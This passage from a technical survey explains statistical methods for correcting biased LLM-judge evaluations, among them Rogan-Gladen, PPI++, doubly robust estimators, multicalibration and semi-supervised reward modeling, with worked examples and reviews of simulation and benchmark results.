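PPI gave 17.5 percent and PPI++ gave 17.6, so the choice of formula hardly affects the estimate, but it does affect the width of the interval. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a Rogan-Gladen interval of 5.5 points to either side, compared with 4.0 for PPI and 5.3 for the human labels alone. The developer would therefore do slightly better to ignore the judge than to correct it with Rogan-Gladen. About 70 percent of the Rogan-Gladen variance comes from the judge's sensitivity, which was estimated from only 36 bad answers.

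The formula can also produce a negative failure rate. This judge flags 1.8 percent of good answers by mistake, so the estimate would be negative if it flagged only 1 percent of another model's answers. This happens easily when the specificity is estimated from only a few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three such labels for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

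*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested the formula on a simulated judge that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 70 percent of incorrect ones. Each run used 1,000 answers that had only the judge's verdict, plus 200 answers with trusted labels, half of them correct and half incorrect. The paper reports 10,000 runs at each of 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100 percent. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time at every value. To adjust for small samples, they add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate, so a judge that is right three times out of three gets a rate of four in five.

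An even split of the trusted labels is rarely the best one. The paper's method starts with a pilot of ten correct and ten incorrect answers, estimates the judge's error rate on each kind, and sets

incorrect / correct = (1 / share passed − 1) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate).

For the judge in the 200-answer example, the rule calls for labeling about 77 bad and 123 good answers instead of 36 and 164, which narrows the interval from 5.5 points to 4.7. But nobody knows which answers are bad until a person has read them. At a failure rate of 17 percent, finding 77 bad answers by random sampling takes about 450 labels. Taking them from the answers the judge flagged would require fewer labels, but then the judge would appear to catch every bad answer. The rule is useful mainly to a developer who already has a stock of known failures, and only if the judge catches those about as often as new ones.

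### Which method wastes fewer labels

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two families directly in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They simulated 2,000 answers at a time, with true rates from 10 to 90 percent and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were each 60, 70 or 80 percent. On average, 20, 100 or 200 of the answers had human labels, and they ran each combination 1,000 times. The 90 percent intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about as often as intended, or more often for Rogan-Gladen with few labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60 percent, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased.

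Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan-Gladen variance is always higher than that of plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. An identity that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives makes the reason easy to see. The Rogan-Gladen estimate equals

(average trusted label) + (1/*J*) × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the trusted sample).

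This is PPI++ with λ set to 1/*J*. In the example, 1/*J* is 1.69 and the judge flagged 12.5 percent of the trusted sample, so the estimate is 18 + 1.69 × (12 − 12.5) ≈ 17.2 percent, as before. The best λ is about 0.8, so the formula gives each flag roughly twice the weight it should. It gives a worse judge even more weight, so if *J* is 0.2, it sets λ to 5, while PPI++ moves λ toward zero.

With plentiful proxy labels, the best λ works out to ρ²/*J*. Because the variance is a parabola in λ, Rogan-Gladen then improves on the trusted labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. That is a hard condition to meet. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades, so in that case the formula cannot beat the human labels at all. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85.4 percent on both before the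 formula helps at any failure rate. At 90 percent on both, it helps if the failure rate is between 17 and 83 percent. (None of the seven judges that the 2025 paper placed on this scale, using votes from the Chatbot Arena website, met the condition.)

The Rogan-Gladen formula loses precision because it leaves out the fact that people found 36 bad answers in 200, not because it models the judge's mistakes. Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested maximum likelihood, which models those mistakes too but uses that count. It picks the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed labels most probable. For pass/fail labels, its large-sample variance equals that of PPI++ with the best λ, and in the 200-answer example it also gives 17.6 percent. In the simulations, its intervals were slightly wider than those of PPI++.

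Both families can handle more than two grades, but not equally easily. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and tends to avoid the extremes. The judge put about 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to about 265. But the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8, because six grades require estimating 30 separate error rates instead of two, and the simulation had only 200 trusted labels for them.

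If true quality is a continuous number, the Rogan-Gladen formula has no direct counterpart without further assumptions, but PPI still works. Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated a judge that scores answers from 1 to 3. True quality averaged 1 for answers scored 1, 2 for answers scored 2, and a value from 3 to 9 for answers scored 3. All the corrected methods stayed reliable. The more the top score understated quality, the more it helped to estimate average quality separately at each score, or as a smooth curve, instead of using a single λ.

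### Reusing one calibration for several models

Precision alone gives little reason to use Rogan-Gladen. The method is appealing because sensitivity and specificity seem to describe the judge, not the model being graded. If so, a developer could measure them once, on one model's answers, and correct the judge's verdicts on every later model without new human labels.

Suppose the 200 trusted labels come from an old model and 40 percent of a new model's answers are bad. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, it flags 25.5 percent of the new answers, and the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to 40 percent. PPI adds the old correction of 5.5 points and gets 31 percent. PPI++ with its old λ of 0.78 gets 28 percent, because the smaller weight keeps the estimate closer to the old model's failure rate.

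*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ran this test with the new model's accuracy fixed at 50 percent and the accuracy in the trusted sample varied from 25 to 75 percent. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not. As the paper states explicitly, this result assumes that the judge's rate of accepting correct answers is the same in both datasets, and so is its rate of accepting incorrect ones. The simulation guarantees this by drawing every verdict from the same two rates, so it confirms the algebra but cannot show whether real judges behave this way.

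The two papers' advice therefore conflicts less than it seems to. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume that the trusted sample is drawn at random from the answers being evaluated, and they leave shifts between datasets to future work. PPI++ is the better choice when there are trusted labels for each model's answers, and the case for Rogan-Gladen applies only to models without them.

Fiedler shows that no other formula avoids the added error from reusing a calibration. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference in their flagged shares is *J* times the difference in their failure rates. Recovering the real difference requires dividing by *J*, which also magnifies any error in the flagged shares. PPI++ magnifies error in the same way if it shares a calibration.

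Now suppose the judge is worse at spotting the new model's mistakes, perhaps because they are subtler, and its sensitivity drops from 0.611 to 0.45. It again flags 12 percent of the answers. The true failure rate is

(0.12 + 0.982 − 1) / (0.45 + 0.982 − 1) ≈ 23.6 percent,

but a developer who reuses the old calibration reports 17.2 percent. The two models appear equally good, although the new one fails over six points more often. The general formula for the bias, with each change measured from the old model to the new one, is

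bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / *J*,

where θ is the new model's true failure rate and *J* comes from the old calibration. More trusted labels from the old model don't reduce this bias.

The errors can be much larger when a weak judge is used to compare two models. Suppose model A answers 70 percent of questions correctly and model B 75 percent. The judge grades 65 percent of A's answers correctly and 80 percent of B's, and for each model it is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. It passes 56 percent of A's answers and 65 percent of B's, so B's 5-point lead looks like 9 points. Correcting both pass rates with A's calibration, where *J* is 0.3, increases the apparent lead to 30 points.

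Fiedler's simulations also had a true difference of five points. In one set, *J* was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. The shared correction became more biased as this gap grew. At a gap of 0.3, it was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals were less reliable. In another set, the gap was only 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals still missed the true difference too often, even for moderately good judges. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias but left wide intervals. PPI++ with labels from each model produced intervals that contained the true difference close to the intended 95 percent of the time throughout.

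Fiedler chose these gaps, so the simulations show the effect of a gap, not how common gaps are. In at least one real case, the effect was severe. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, a judge accepted 99 percent of one model's correct reasoning but only 75 percent of the other's. The shared correction then placed the better model 33 points behind when it was actually 5 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share the calibration, but one that includes zero is much weaker evidence for sharing it, since there may just be too few labels to detect a difference. With 200 trusted labels on each model in the example above, the drop in sensitivity from 0.611 to 0.45 would go undetected about two times in three. A developer with 200 trusted labels on the new model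 also doesn't need the old calibration and can use PPI++ instead.

Sharing a calibration within one project is more defensible, but it relies on the same assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find similar points in different reviews of a scientific paper. The researchers estimated its sensitivity from 70 labeled pairs and its specificity from 94, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge as a limitation that this assumes the same error rates for all the pairs. Their intervals account for chance error in the two estimates, but not for rates that differ between kinds of pairs. With enough labels, a developer can estimate the rates separately for, say, short and long answers, and correct each group with its own rates.

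### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

Knowing the judge's error rates exactly would be extremely valuable. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prove that maximum likelihood would then have a variance equal to that of the trusted labels alone divided by

1 + (*N*/*n*) × ρ².

This has no upper limit. With 50 proxy labels per trusted label and the example's ρ² of 0.47, the trusted labels would be worth about 24 times their number. With PPI++, which must estimate the judge's errors from the trusted sample, they would be worth 1.9 times their number.

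If the assumed rates are wrong, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data the developer collects. In the example, assuming a false-alarm rate one percentage point too high lowers the estimated failure rate by about 1.4 points. The same error in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.3 points. The false-alarm rate matters more because most answers are good, and it matters even more when failures are rarer.

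Shen and colleagues therefore confine each rate to a range instead of fixing it. The range is a 75 percent credible interval calculated from the trusted sample. In the 200-answer example, the judge's sensitivity would have to lie between about 51 and 69 percent and its false-alarm rate between about 1 and 4 percent. The maximum-likelihood values, 60 and 1.7 percent, are already inside these ranges, so the estimate stays at 17.6 percent. The limits change the estimate only when the large set of verdicts would otherwise pull the estimated rates outside these ranges.

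In simulations with two groups of answers, the method's mean squared error was about the same as that of PPI++ or lower. A version with separate limits for each group did even better when the judge's error rates differed between groups. On real data, the gain without groups was at most about 9 percent, roughly the same as the gain from 10 percent more trusted labels. With groups based on the judge's confidence, the gain reached about 30 percent, mostly when there were few labels.

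This gain is modest and comes with weaker guarantees. The proofs cover error rates fixed in advance, not ranges calculated from the same labels used to estimate the failure rate. A developer could get tighter limits from an earlier model's calibration, but would again have to assume that the judge treats both models alike.

### When the raters are not a random sample

All of these simulations draw the trusted sample at random, or at least at random among answers with the same true label. But human ratings often depend on who gives them. Crowdworkers may be younger than a chatbot's users, and some skip the most upsetting conversations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines a correction for both problems with ratings from an LLM judge prompted to answer as a person of a given age, race or education.

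Their estimator has the same form as AIPW, the missing-data method that PPI resembles:

estimate = (average predicted rating in the target population) + (weighted average of actual − predicted rating among the ratings collected).

The predictions come from a model trained on the human ratings, with the judge's rating as one of its inputs. The weight is the density ratio divided by the chance that a rater completes the task. If older people are half of the users but a tenth of the raters, and they complete half of their tasks, each of their ratings gets a weight of (0.5 / 0.1) / 0.5 = 10.

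As with AIPW, only one of the two models has to be accurate, a property called double robustness. The errors in the second term average out to zero under any weights if the predictions are accurate, and the second term removes the predictions' bias if the weights are accurate. The proof requires the product of the two models' errors to shrink faster than 1/√*N*. Both models can therefore be somewhat wrong, since an error of a tenth in each contributes only about a hundredth to the result.

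Guerdan and colleagues tested this on one fully simulated dataset and two partly real ones. PRISM contains real conversations, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. DICES has real human safety ratings, 25 for each of 300 conversations. In both, they simulated the judge's ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ratings, and they varied the mix of raters and conversations, the dropout rate and the quality of the judge. The table shows how often 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average, averaged over all conditions. RePPI is a version of PPI that replaces λ with a flexible model.

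| Method | Fully simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ did badly because these tests break its main assumption, that the trusted sample is random. Its result is therefore not evidence against using it when that assumption holds. Still, the simulated dropout rates are realistic. DICES excluded 19 of 123 raters for failing attention checks. The doubly robust intervals were wider than those from PPI++, but not unreasonably so. On PRISM's 100-point scale, they spanned 1.7 points on average, compared with 1.0 for PPI++.

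The last two rows differ only in how the method finds the weights. One estimates the density ratio and the completion chance separately, then divides the first by the second, which produces extreme weights when the completion chance is small. The other learns this quotient in one step, which avoids many of these extreme weights. This helped most on DICES, where the weights depend on the text of the conversations, but the intervals there still missed the true value in 14 percent of trials instead of the intended 5 percent.

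The method still needs the covariate-shift assumption, which the simulated dropout rules satisfy. If the raters who quit are more offended than raters of the same age, race and education who stay, the estimate will be too favorable.

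## Benchmark and production tests of corrected judges

Benchmark tests replace the simulated judges with real ones and use real human labels. *AutoEval Done Right* (2025) applied PPI to rankings of computer-vision models, to models that predict how well altered proteins work, and to language models that people had compared in pairs on Chatbot Arena. The corrected estimates were more accurate and had narrower intervals than estimates from human labels alone. Later studies measured how many human labels such a gain is equivalent to.

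### Search results

Precision@K, a common measure of a search engine, is the share of the first *K* results that are relevant, averaged over queries. PPI needs one trusted label and one proxy label for each sampled unit. Here the unit is a query, but people and judges label one product at a time. Treating each product as a separate unit would make the confidence interval too narrow, because the results of one query tend to be good or bad together.

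*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) turns the judge's labels into one score per query. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant. Only the first *K* results affect the score, so the method considers just 2ᴷ combinations of yes-or-no relevance labels, or 16 when *K* is 4, instead of the far too many combinations possible for a catalog of millions of products. It then calculates the probability of each combination and uses these probabilities as weights to average the precision over all of them.

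Suppose the judge gives four results relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the expected precision is 0.65. If people find three of the four relevant, the trusted score is 0.75, and this query adds 0.10 to the measured error. PPI++ then works as usual, with each query as one item.

Computing expected Precision@K does not require even the 16 combinations, because it is the average of the four probabilities, whether or not the relevance of one result depends on another. The combinations would matter for a measure such as the chance that at least one result is relevant, but multiplying the probabilities would assume that the results are independent, which may be false.

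The public test used ESCI, a set of difficult Amazon shopping queries with human relevance labels. Divekar and Majumder kept the products labeled "exact" or "irrelevant" and dropped the ambiguous ones, which probably made the judge's task easier. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that the standard error of Precision@4 was 4.45 points with 30 human-labeled queries. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 queries lowered it to 3.50. Since (4.45 / 3.50)² is about 1.6, matching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 48 queries.

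That figure is rough. Another table in the full paper lists a standard error of 4.45 for the same judge with the same numbers of queries, which would mean no gain. In that table, the standard error is 3.45 with 300 judged queries and 3.67 with 3,000, although extra proxy labels should not make a well-tuned estimate worse. The published plots use 50 random draws of the trusted sample, and a standard error estimated from 50 draws is uncertain by about 10 percent. Divekar and Majumder also used the labeled queries to recalibrate the judge's scores. If these were the same queries that measured its bias, the estimate is no longer strictly guaranteed to be unbiased.

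Sonnet's verdicts cost $946 and were worth about 18 more labeled queries. With four products per query, that is roughly $13 per human label saved, which may be more than the label would have cost. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts cost $79 and were worth about ten more queries, or $2 per label. Judging fewer queries would also have reduced the cost, since a hundred judged queries per trusted one already give nearly all the possible precision.

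### A live test in a shopping app

Divekar and Majumder also used the method to choose which of two prompts to launch in an Amazon shopping service in India, where many customers type Hindi words in Latin script. The prompts instructed a language model to rewrite such queries before the search. The first told the model to translate queries and fix errors. The second also told it to keep Indian terms such as "kurti", which appear untranslated in the product catalog. The service had no dedicated annotators, and the engineers had only a few days before the launch.

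They sampled about 8,500 moderately popular queries, labeled the top four results for 100 of them by hand, and used the judge to label the rest. The "100 human labels" are therefore at least 400 relevance judgments, and up to 1,200 if the existing search and the two prompts all returned different products. Divekar puts the expert time at two hours.

The corrected estimates placed the first prompt ahead of the second, and both ahead of the existing search. In an A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers, the first prompt raised daily sales by 4.07 percent. Divekar reports that the test confirmed the whole ranking, but gives sales figures only for the first prompt.

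The judge's uncorrected scores could not distinguish the versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that inflated all the scores similarly. An equal bias would leave the differences between scores unchanged, so the judge probably also compressed those differences, as happens when a judge passes many bad results.

The A/B test is good evidence that the first prompt was worth launching, but much weaker evidence that the correction works, because a method that ranked the three versions at random would pick the best one a third of the time and get the whole order right a sixth of the time. The human labels alone also favored the first prompt over the existing search, by 65.7 to 61.1 percent on Precision@4. One launch is too few to check whether the 95 percent intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time, and sales depend on more than relevance. A company could learn much more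 by recording the corrected estimate before each of several dozen launches and comparing it with a large human audit afterwards.

### Comparing translation systems

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, asked how much the correction helps in deciding which of two systems is better. They used six datasets from WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition. Each contains 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, translations by 11 to 17 systems, human scores for every translation, and scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

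For each pair of systems, the trusted label is the difference between the two human scores on the same text, and the proxy label is the difference between the two metric scores. When proxy labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between these differences. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems. The best metric on each dataset saved 9 to 19 percent of the human labels. GEMBA, an LLM judge included in three of the datasets, saved 6 to 9 percent. BLEU, an old metric based on shared wording, saved at most 4.3 percent.

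These savings are close to the 7 to 13 percent that Chaganty and colleagues found in 2018, although the metrics have improved since then. One reason they are not larger is that comparing two systems is harder than measuring one. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, the best metric's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the human scores of a single system's translations. That would save about a third of the labels needed to measure one system, but the same metric saved only 12 percent when comparing two. People and metrics probably agree best on which texts are hard to translate, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes much of that agreement.

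A developer comparing two systems can often save more human labels by giving both systems the same texts than by using a metric, and at no extra cost. With human labels alone, using different texts for each system raised the variance by 16 to 181 percent on average, depending on the dataset. On five of the six datasets, sharing the texts reduced the variance more than the best metric did.

The usual ways of choosing a metric are also poor predictors of how many labels it will save. On the English–German data, the metric COMET-20 came first on two standard measures of how well a metric ranks whole systems, but tenth in labels saved. The correction depends on how closely the metric tracks people's scores on individual texts, and a metric can rank systems well on average without tracking those scores closely.

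To test the intervals, Gao and colleagues repeatedly revealed human scores for 20 to 200 texts and used only the metric scores for another 800. The 95 percent intervals from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

Significance tests were less reliable in small samples. In simulations with no true difference and 20 trusted labels, the standard PPI++ test found a difference in up to 12.3 percent of runs instead of the intended 5 percent. Most of the excess came from estimating λ and the variances from so few labels. A permutation test stayed near 5 percent. It reverses the sign of the human and metric differences for randomly chosen texts, refits λ, and repeats this many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone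 produces. It detects fewer real differences but is safer with 20 or 30 labels.

### The measured savings compared

The table lists these results alongside two from earlier sections. The last column shows how many human labels one trusted label was equivalent to once the proxy labels were added.

| Study | What people judged | Proxy | Human labels used | Labels saved | Worth of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
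| Chaganty and colleagues | Summaries and answers | Automatic metrics | About 10,000 | 7–13% | 1.08–1.15 |
| Gao and colleagues | Differences between translation systems | GEMBA, an LLM judge | 1,098–1,955 texts per dataset | 6–9% | 1.07–1.10 |
| Gao and colleagues | Differences between translation systems | Best metric on each dataset | 1,098–1,955 texts per dataset | 9–19% | 1.10–1.23 |
| Divekar and Majumder | Search results | Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 queries | 38%, or none in a second table | 1.6, or 1.0 |
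| Fisch and colleagues | Summaries | Automatic rater, with stratification | 300 ratings | 50% | 2 |

The highest figure is for PPI++ combined with stratification. Liu and colleagues found that stratification alone can provide most of the gain. No result in the table exceeds two, the ceiling that Dorner and colleagues proved for a judge no more accurate than the model it grades. Only Divekar and Majumder, who published in a conference track for deployed applications, followed their estimate with a live test.

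Planning examples can assume much stronger agreement between judge and human ratings than these tests found. Kim calculates that 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge ratings can match 200 human reviews, assuming a ρ² of 0.70 between judge and human ratings. The ESCI result implies a ρ² of about 0.38, at which Kim's formula requires 129 human reviews with the same 2,000 judge ratings. The best metric on the English–German translations had a ρ² of 0.155, which raises the requirement to 172. A developer without a pilot should plan with ρ² values like these two.

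Even a small saving is an argument against a common practice that Kim criticizes. Developers have experts rate a convenience sample (whatever items are at hand) and check how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement is high enough, the judge does all further grading alone, and the human ratings are not used in the result. Kim objects that developers seldom justify the sample's size, and that high agreement does not prove that the judge and experts are rating the same quality. Agreement can also vary widely within one task. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

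The judge in the 200-answer example would probably pass such a check and still produce a failure rate more than five percentage points too low. Keeping the human labels in the calculation requires no extra labeling and removes the bias, but only if the developer drew the labeled sample at random. Kim accepts that a judge alone may be good enough when little is at stake and the quality being rated is well defined.

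### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know how a label relates to other variables, for example whether longer news articles are more likely to contain misinformation. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) corrects the label of every document and then runs an ordinary regression on the corrected labels, while PPI leaves the labels as they are and corrects the regression.

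In DSL, experts label documents with known probabilities. A second model learns from those labels to predict what an expert would say, using the language model's label and the other variables. Call its prediction *g*, the expert's label *y*, and the chance of expert review π. The corrected label is

*g* + (*y* − *g*) / π if an expert labeled the document, and *g* otherwise.

Suppose experts review one document in ten, and *g* is 0.7 for a certain kind of document, but experts would say yes to 60 percent of them. A reviewed document gets a corrected label of 3.7 if the expert says yes and −6.3 if the expert says no. Neither value makes sense on its own, but they average −0.3 over the reviewed documents. Unreviewed documents keep the label 0.7, so the average across all documents of this kind is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.60, which matches the experts' 60 percent. This is AIPW applied to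 each label. As in cross-prediction, the model that predicts a document's label is not trained on that label.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets: product reviews, misinformation, biographies and offensive German posts. Four language models supplied the proxy labels. For each dataset, a regression with four variables predicted a yes-or-no label, and the target was the regression result when every document had an expert label. The comparison started at 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that. Each setting was repeated 250 times.

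Averaged over datasets and language models, PPI came closer to the target than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and DSL came closer than PPI at almost every size. But on the misinformation data, DSL did worse than both, however many expert labels it had. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not find the cause. They ruled out failures of the fitting procedure, and the agreement between experts and language models did not predict the problem. They suggest the instability of weighted estimates as one possible explanation, which the values of 3.7 and −6.3 illustrate.

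DSL's average performance alone is therefore not enough reason to choose it. It is sensible to compare both methods' intervals with the interval from expert labels alone, but picking the narrowest interval afterwards would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Correcting a judge group by group

A correction that is right on average can leave large errors in parts of the data. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers half the time, regardless of which is longer. A judge's confidence in the first answer averages 60 percent when it is longer and 40 percent when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, the judge's average error is zero, so PPI has nothing to subtract. Yet the judge still favors a wordy model over a concise one. The Rogan-Gladen formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* has the same limitation if it uses one pair of error rates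 for all answers.

Multicalibration, unlike PPI, changes the judge's individual verdicts. It requires the judge's average error to be close to zero in many groups at once, and at each confidence level within them. The basic procedure finds a group where the judge's confidence is too high or too low, adjusts it, and repeats until no large error remains.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that choose between two answers. Its method, CaLLM, uses an algorithm to search for groups with systematic errors, so it does not need a list of groups. CaLLM converts both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and gives the algorithm the judge's confidence and the difference between the two embeddings.

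The biases the method can correct depend on what the embeddings contain. The paper proves an upper bound on the bias that remains in a group nobody has named. One term in the bound is the product of two gaps: how much of the judge's error the embeddings fail to capture, and how much of the group's membership they fail to capture. This term is small if either gap is small, but if both are large, the bias can remain even when the judge is perfectly calibrated on all the information available to the algorithm. Telling the algorithm which pairs belong to the group closes the second gap, but the developer has to suspect the bias beforehand.

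The main tests used an open-weight judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and five sets of human preferences. Without named groups, CaLLM reduced the largest calibration error by a median of 64 percent for errors linked to answer position, 60 percent for length, and 46 percent for the judge's own model family. The judge's agreement with people also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the groups lowered the length error by another 32 percent on average.

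These gains required far more human labels than a small trusted sample contains. The datasets had from 709 to about 73,900 labeled pairs, and CaLLM was trained on four-fifths of them at a time. The remaining position error was 2.8 percent on the largest dataset and 13.4 percent on the smallest. On a dataset of about 3,000 pairs, two methods that need no human labels did better than CaLLM on position bias, except when CaLLM was given the groups. One runs the judge on both orders of the answers and averages the results, and the other interleaves parts of the two answers.

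With 200 trusted labels, a group that makes up a tenth of the data has about 20 of them. The standard error of a preference rate measured on 20 pairs is about 11 points, so a 10-point bias in that group would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer with so few labels can check two or three large groups that are likely to matter, such as longer and shorter answers, but cannot search for groups it has not identified in advance.

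The labels are also specific to a judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared fifteen judges and found that some favored the answer shown first and others the one shown second. A correction learned for one judge could therefore make another worse. The paper also warns against estimating bias from a judge's comparisons alone, since a preference for longer answers may partly reflect their quality.

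## Training experiments: reward models and preference training

PPI corrects a failure rate but doesn't change the individual labels, so training on the labels requires another method. In pseudo-labeling, the developer trains a model on the trusted labels, has it label everything else, keeps the labels the model is most confident about, trains again on the enlarged set, and repeats. In loss correction, the developer trains on the unchanged AI labels and adds a loss term, computed on the trusted sample, that offsets their bias.

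### One coefficient apart

Suppose a model picks the better answer in each of 10,000 pairs. In 1,000 of the pairs, the longer answer is padded. People would choose the shorter answer in 60 percent of these, but the model confidently chooses the longer one every time. A separate trusted sample of 200 pairs contains about 20 with a padded longer answer, and people chose the shorter answer in 12 of them.

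Pseudo-labeling trains on 1,008 labels that favor the padded answer and 12 that favor the shorter one. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because the model is confident about these pairs. Loss correction counts each trusted pair 50 times, since there are 50 times as many AI-labeled pairs as trusted ones. Where the human and model labels differ, it subtracts the model's label and adds the human one. The 12 differing pairs therefore shift the weight of 600 labels, leaving 400 for the padded answers and 600 for the shorter ones, which matches the 60 percent of pairs where people prefer the shorter answer.

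Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, show that the two methods differ by a single coefficient, *c*. Both minimize

(average AI-label loss over all *N* + *n* items) + *c* × (total trusted-label loss − total AI-label loss, over the *n* trusted items).

Pseudo-labeling sets *c* to 1 / (*N* + *n*), which replaces the AI label with the trusted one wherever there is one. Setting *c* to 1/*n* instead makes the loss unbiased and, for an average, recovers PPI. In the 200-answer example from earlier sections, pseudo-labeling would give 12.1 percent (1,200 flags from the judge plus 36 from people, out of 10,200 answers), while the corrected estimate is 17.5 percent. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pseudo-label loss can keep moving a model away from the best parameters no matter how many AI-labeled items the developer adds. They note that filtering by confidence does not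 fix this.

Pseudo-labeling still has two advantages. Its loss is much less noisy because it never multiplies a trusted label by 50, and a model that has learned a rule correctly from a few labels can apply that rule to many more cases.

### Pseudo-labels for robots and reward models

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used pseudo-labels to train simulated robots. As in RLHF, a reward model learns from comparisons, in this case between short clips of a robot's behavior. The robot's past behavior supplies an almost unlimited number of unlabeled clips. SURF trained on a pair of these if the reward model was more than 99 percent sure which clip was better, or 99.9 percent for some tasks. It also cropped clips at random, assuming that slightly shifting or shortening them would not change the result of the comparison.

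With SURF, 400 comparisons were enough for a robot to learn to open a window as well as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method SURF builds on, needed 2,500. In a test on a simulated walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and lowering the confidence threshold to 95 percent made the results worse.

These conditions were favorable because the teacher was a program that computed its choices from the true reward, so every trusted label was correct and the reward model had one consistent rule to learn. Human preferences about text are noisier and depend on more factors.

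*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries the same approach on text. The method, SSRM, first trains a language model on the trusted pairs to predict which of two responses people prefer. The model then labels every other pair and assigns each label a probability. SSRM adds the pairs whose labels have a probability of at least 0.8 to the trusted ones and continues training on the combined set. He, Wang and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, relabeling the untrusted pairs each time. They point out that without the threshold, the model would only learn its own existing predictions and would not improve.

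The researchers took about 700,000 labeled pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores about 50 percent. PairRM is a small reward model that had already been trained on other preference data.

| Model | Trusted pairs used | Trusted pairs only | After three rounds of SSRM | All labels trusted |
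|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 (a quarter) | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 (a sixteenth) | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM 0.4B | none added | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

SSRM recovered about three quarters of the gap for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. Its labels also produced a somewhat better chatbot. An unaligned Gemma model trained on them with DPO scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 when the labels came from the reward model trained on trusted pairs alone.

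The trusted samples are small only compared with the full dataset. Even 43,750 pairs is far more than most developers could have experts label. The choice of fractions also favors the method, since He and colleagues report that Llama had little left to gain from unlabeled pairs after training on a quarter of the labels.

The averages also hide a decline. One part of RewardBench, called Chat Hard, tends to favor shorter responses, and another, called Chat, tends to favor longer ones. PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53 to 43 percent over the three rounds, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy on safety questions rose from 40 to 89 percent. He and colleagues attribute the low Chat Hard scores to small models being unable to satisfy both preferences at once. Confident errors about length, reinforced in each round, would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not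 separate the two explanations. With Gemma, most of the damage came earlier. Training on the trusted pairs had already lowered its Chat Hard score from 50 to 36 percent, and SSRM left it there. (Training on all the labels gave 37.5 percent, so the fault may lie partly in the datasets.)

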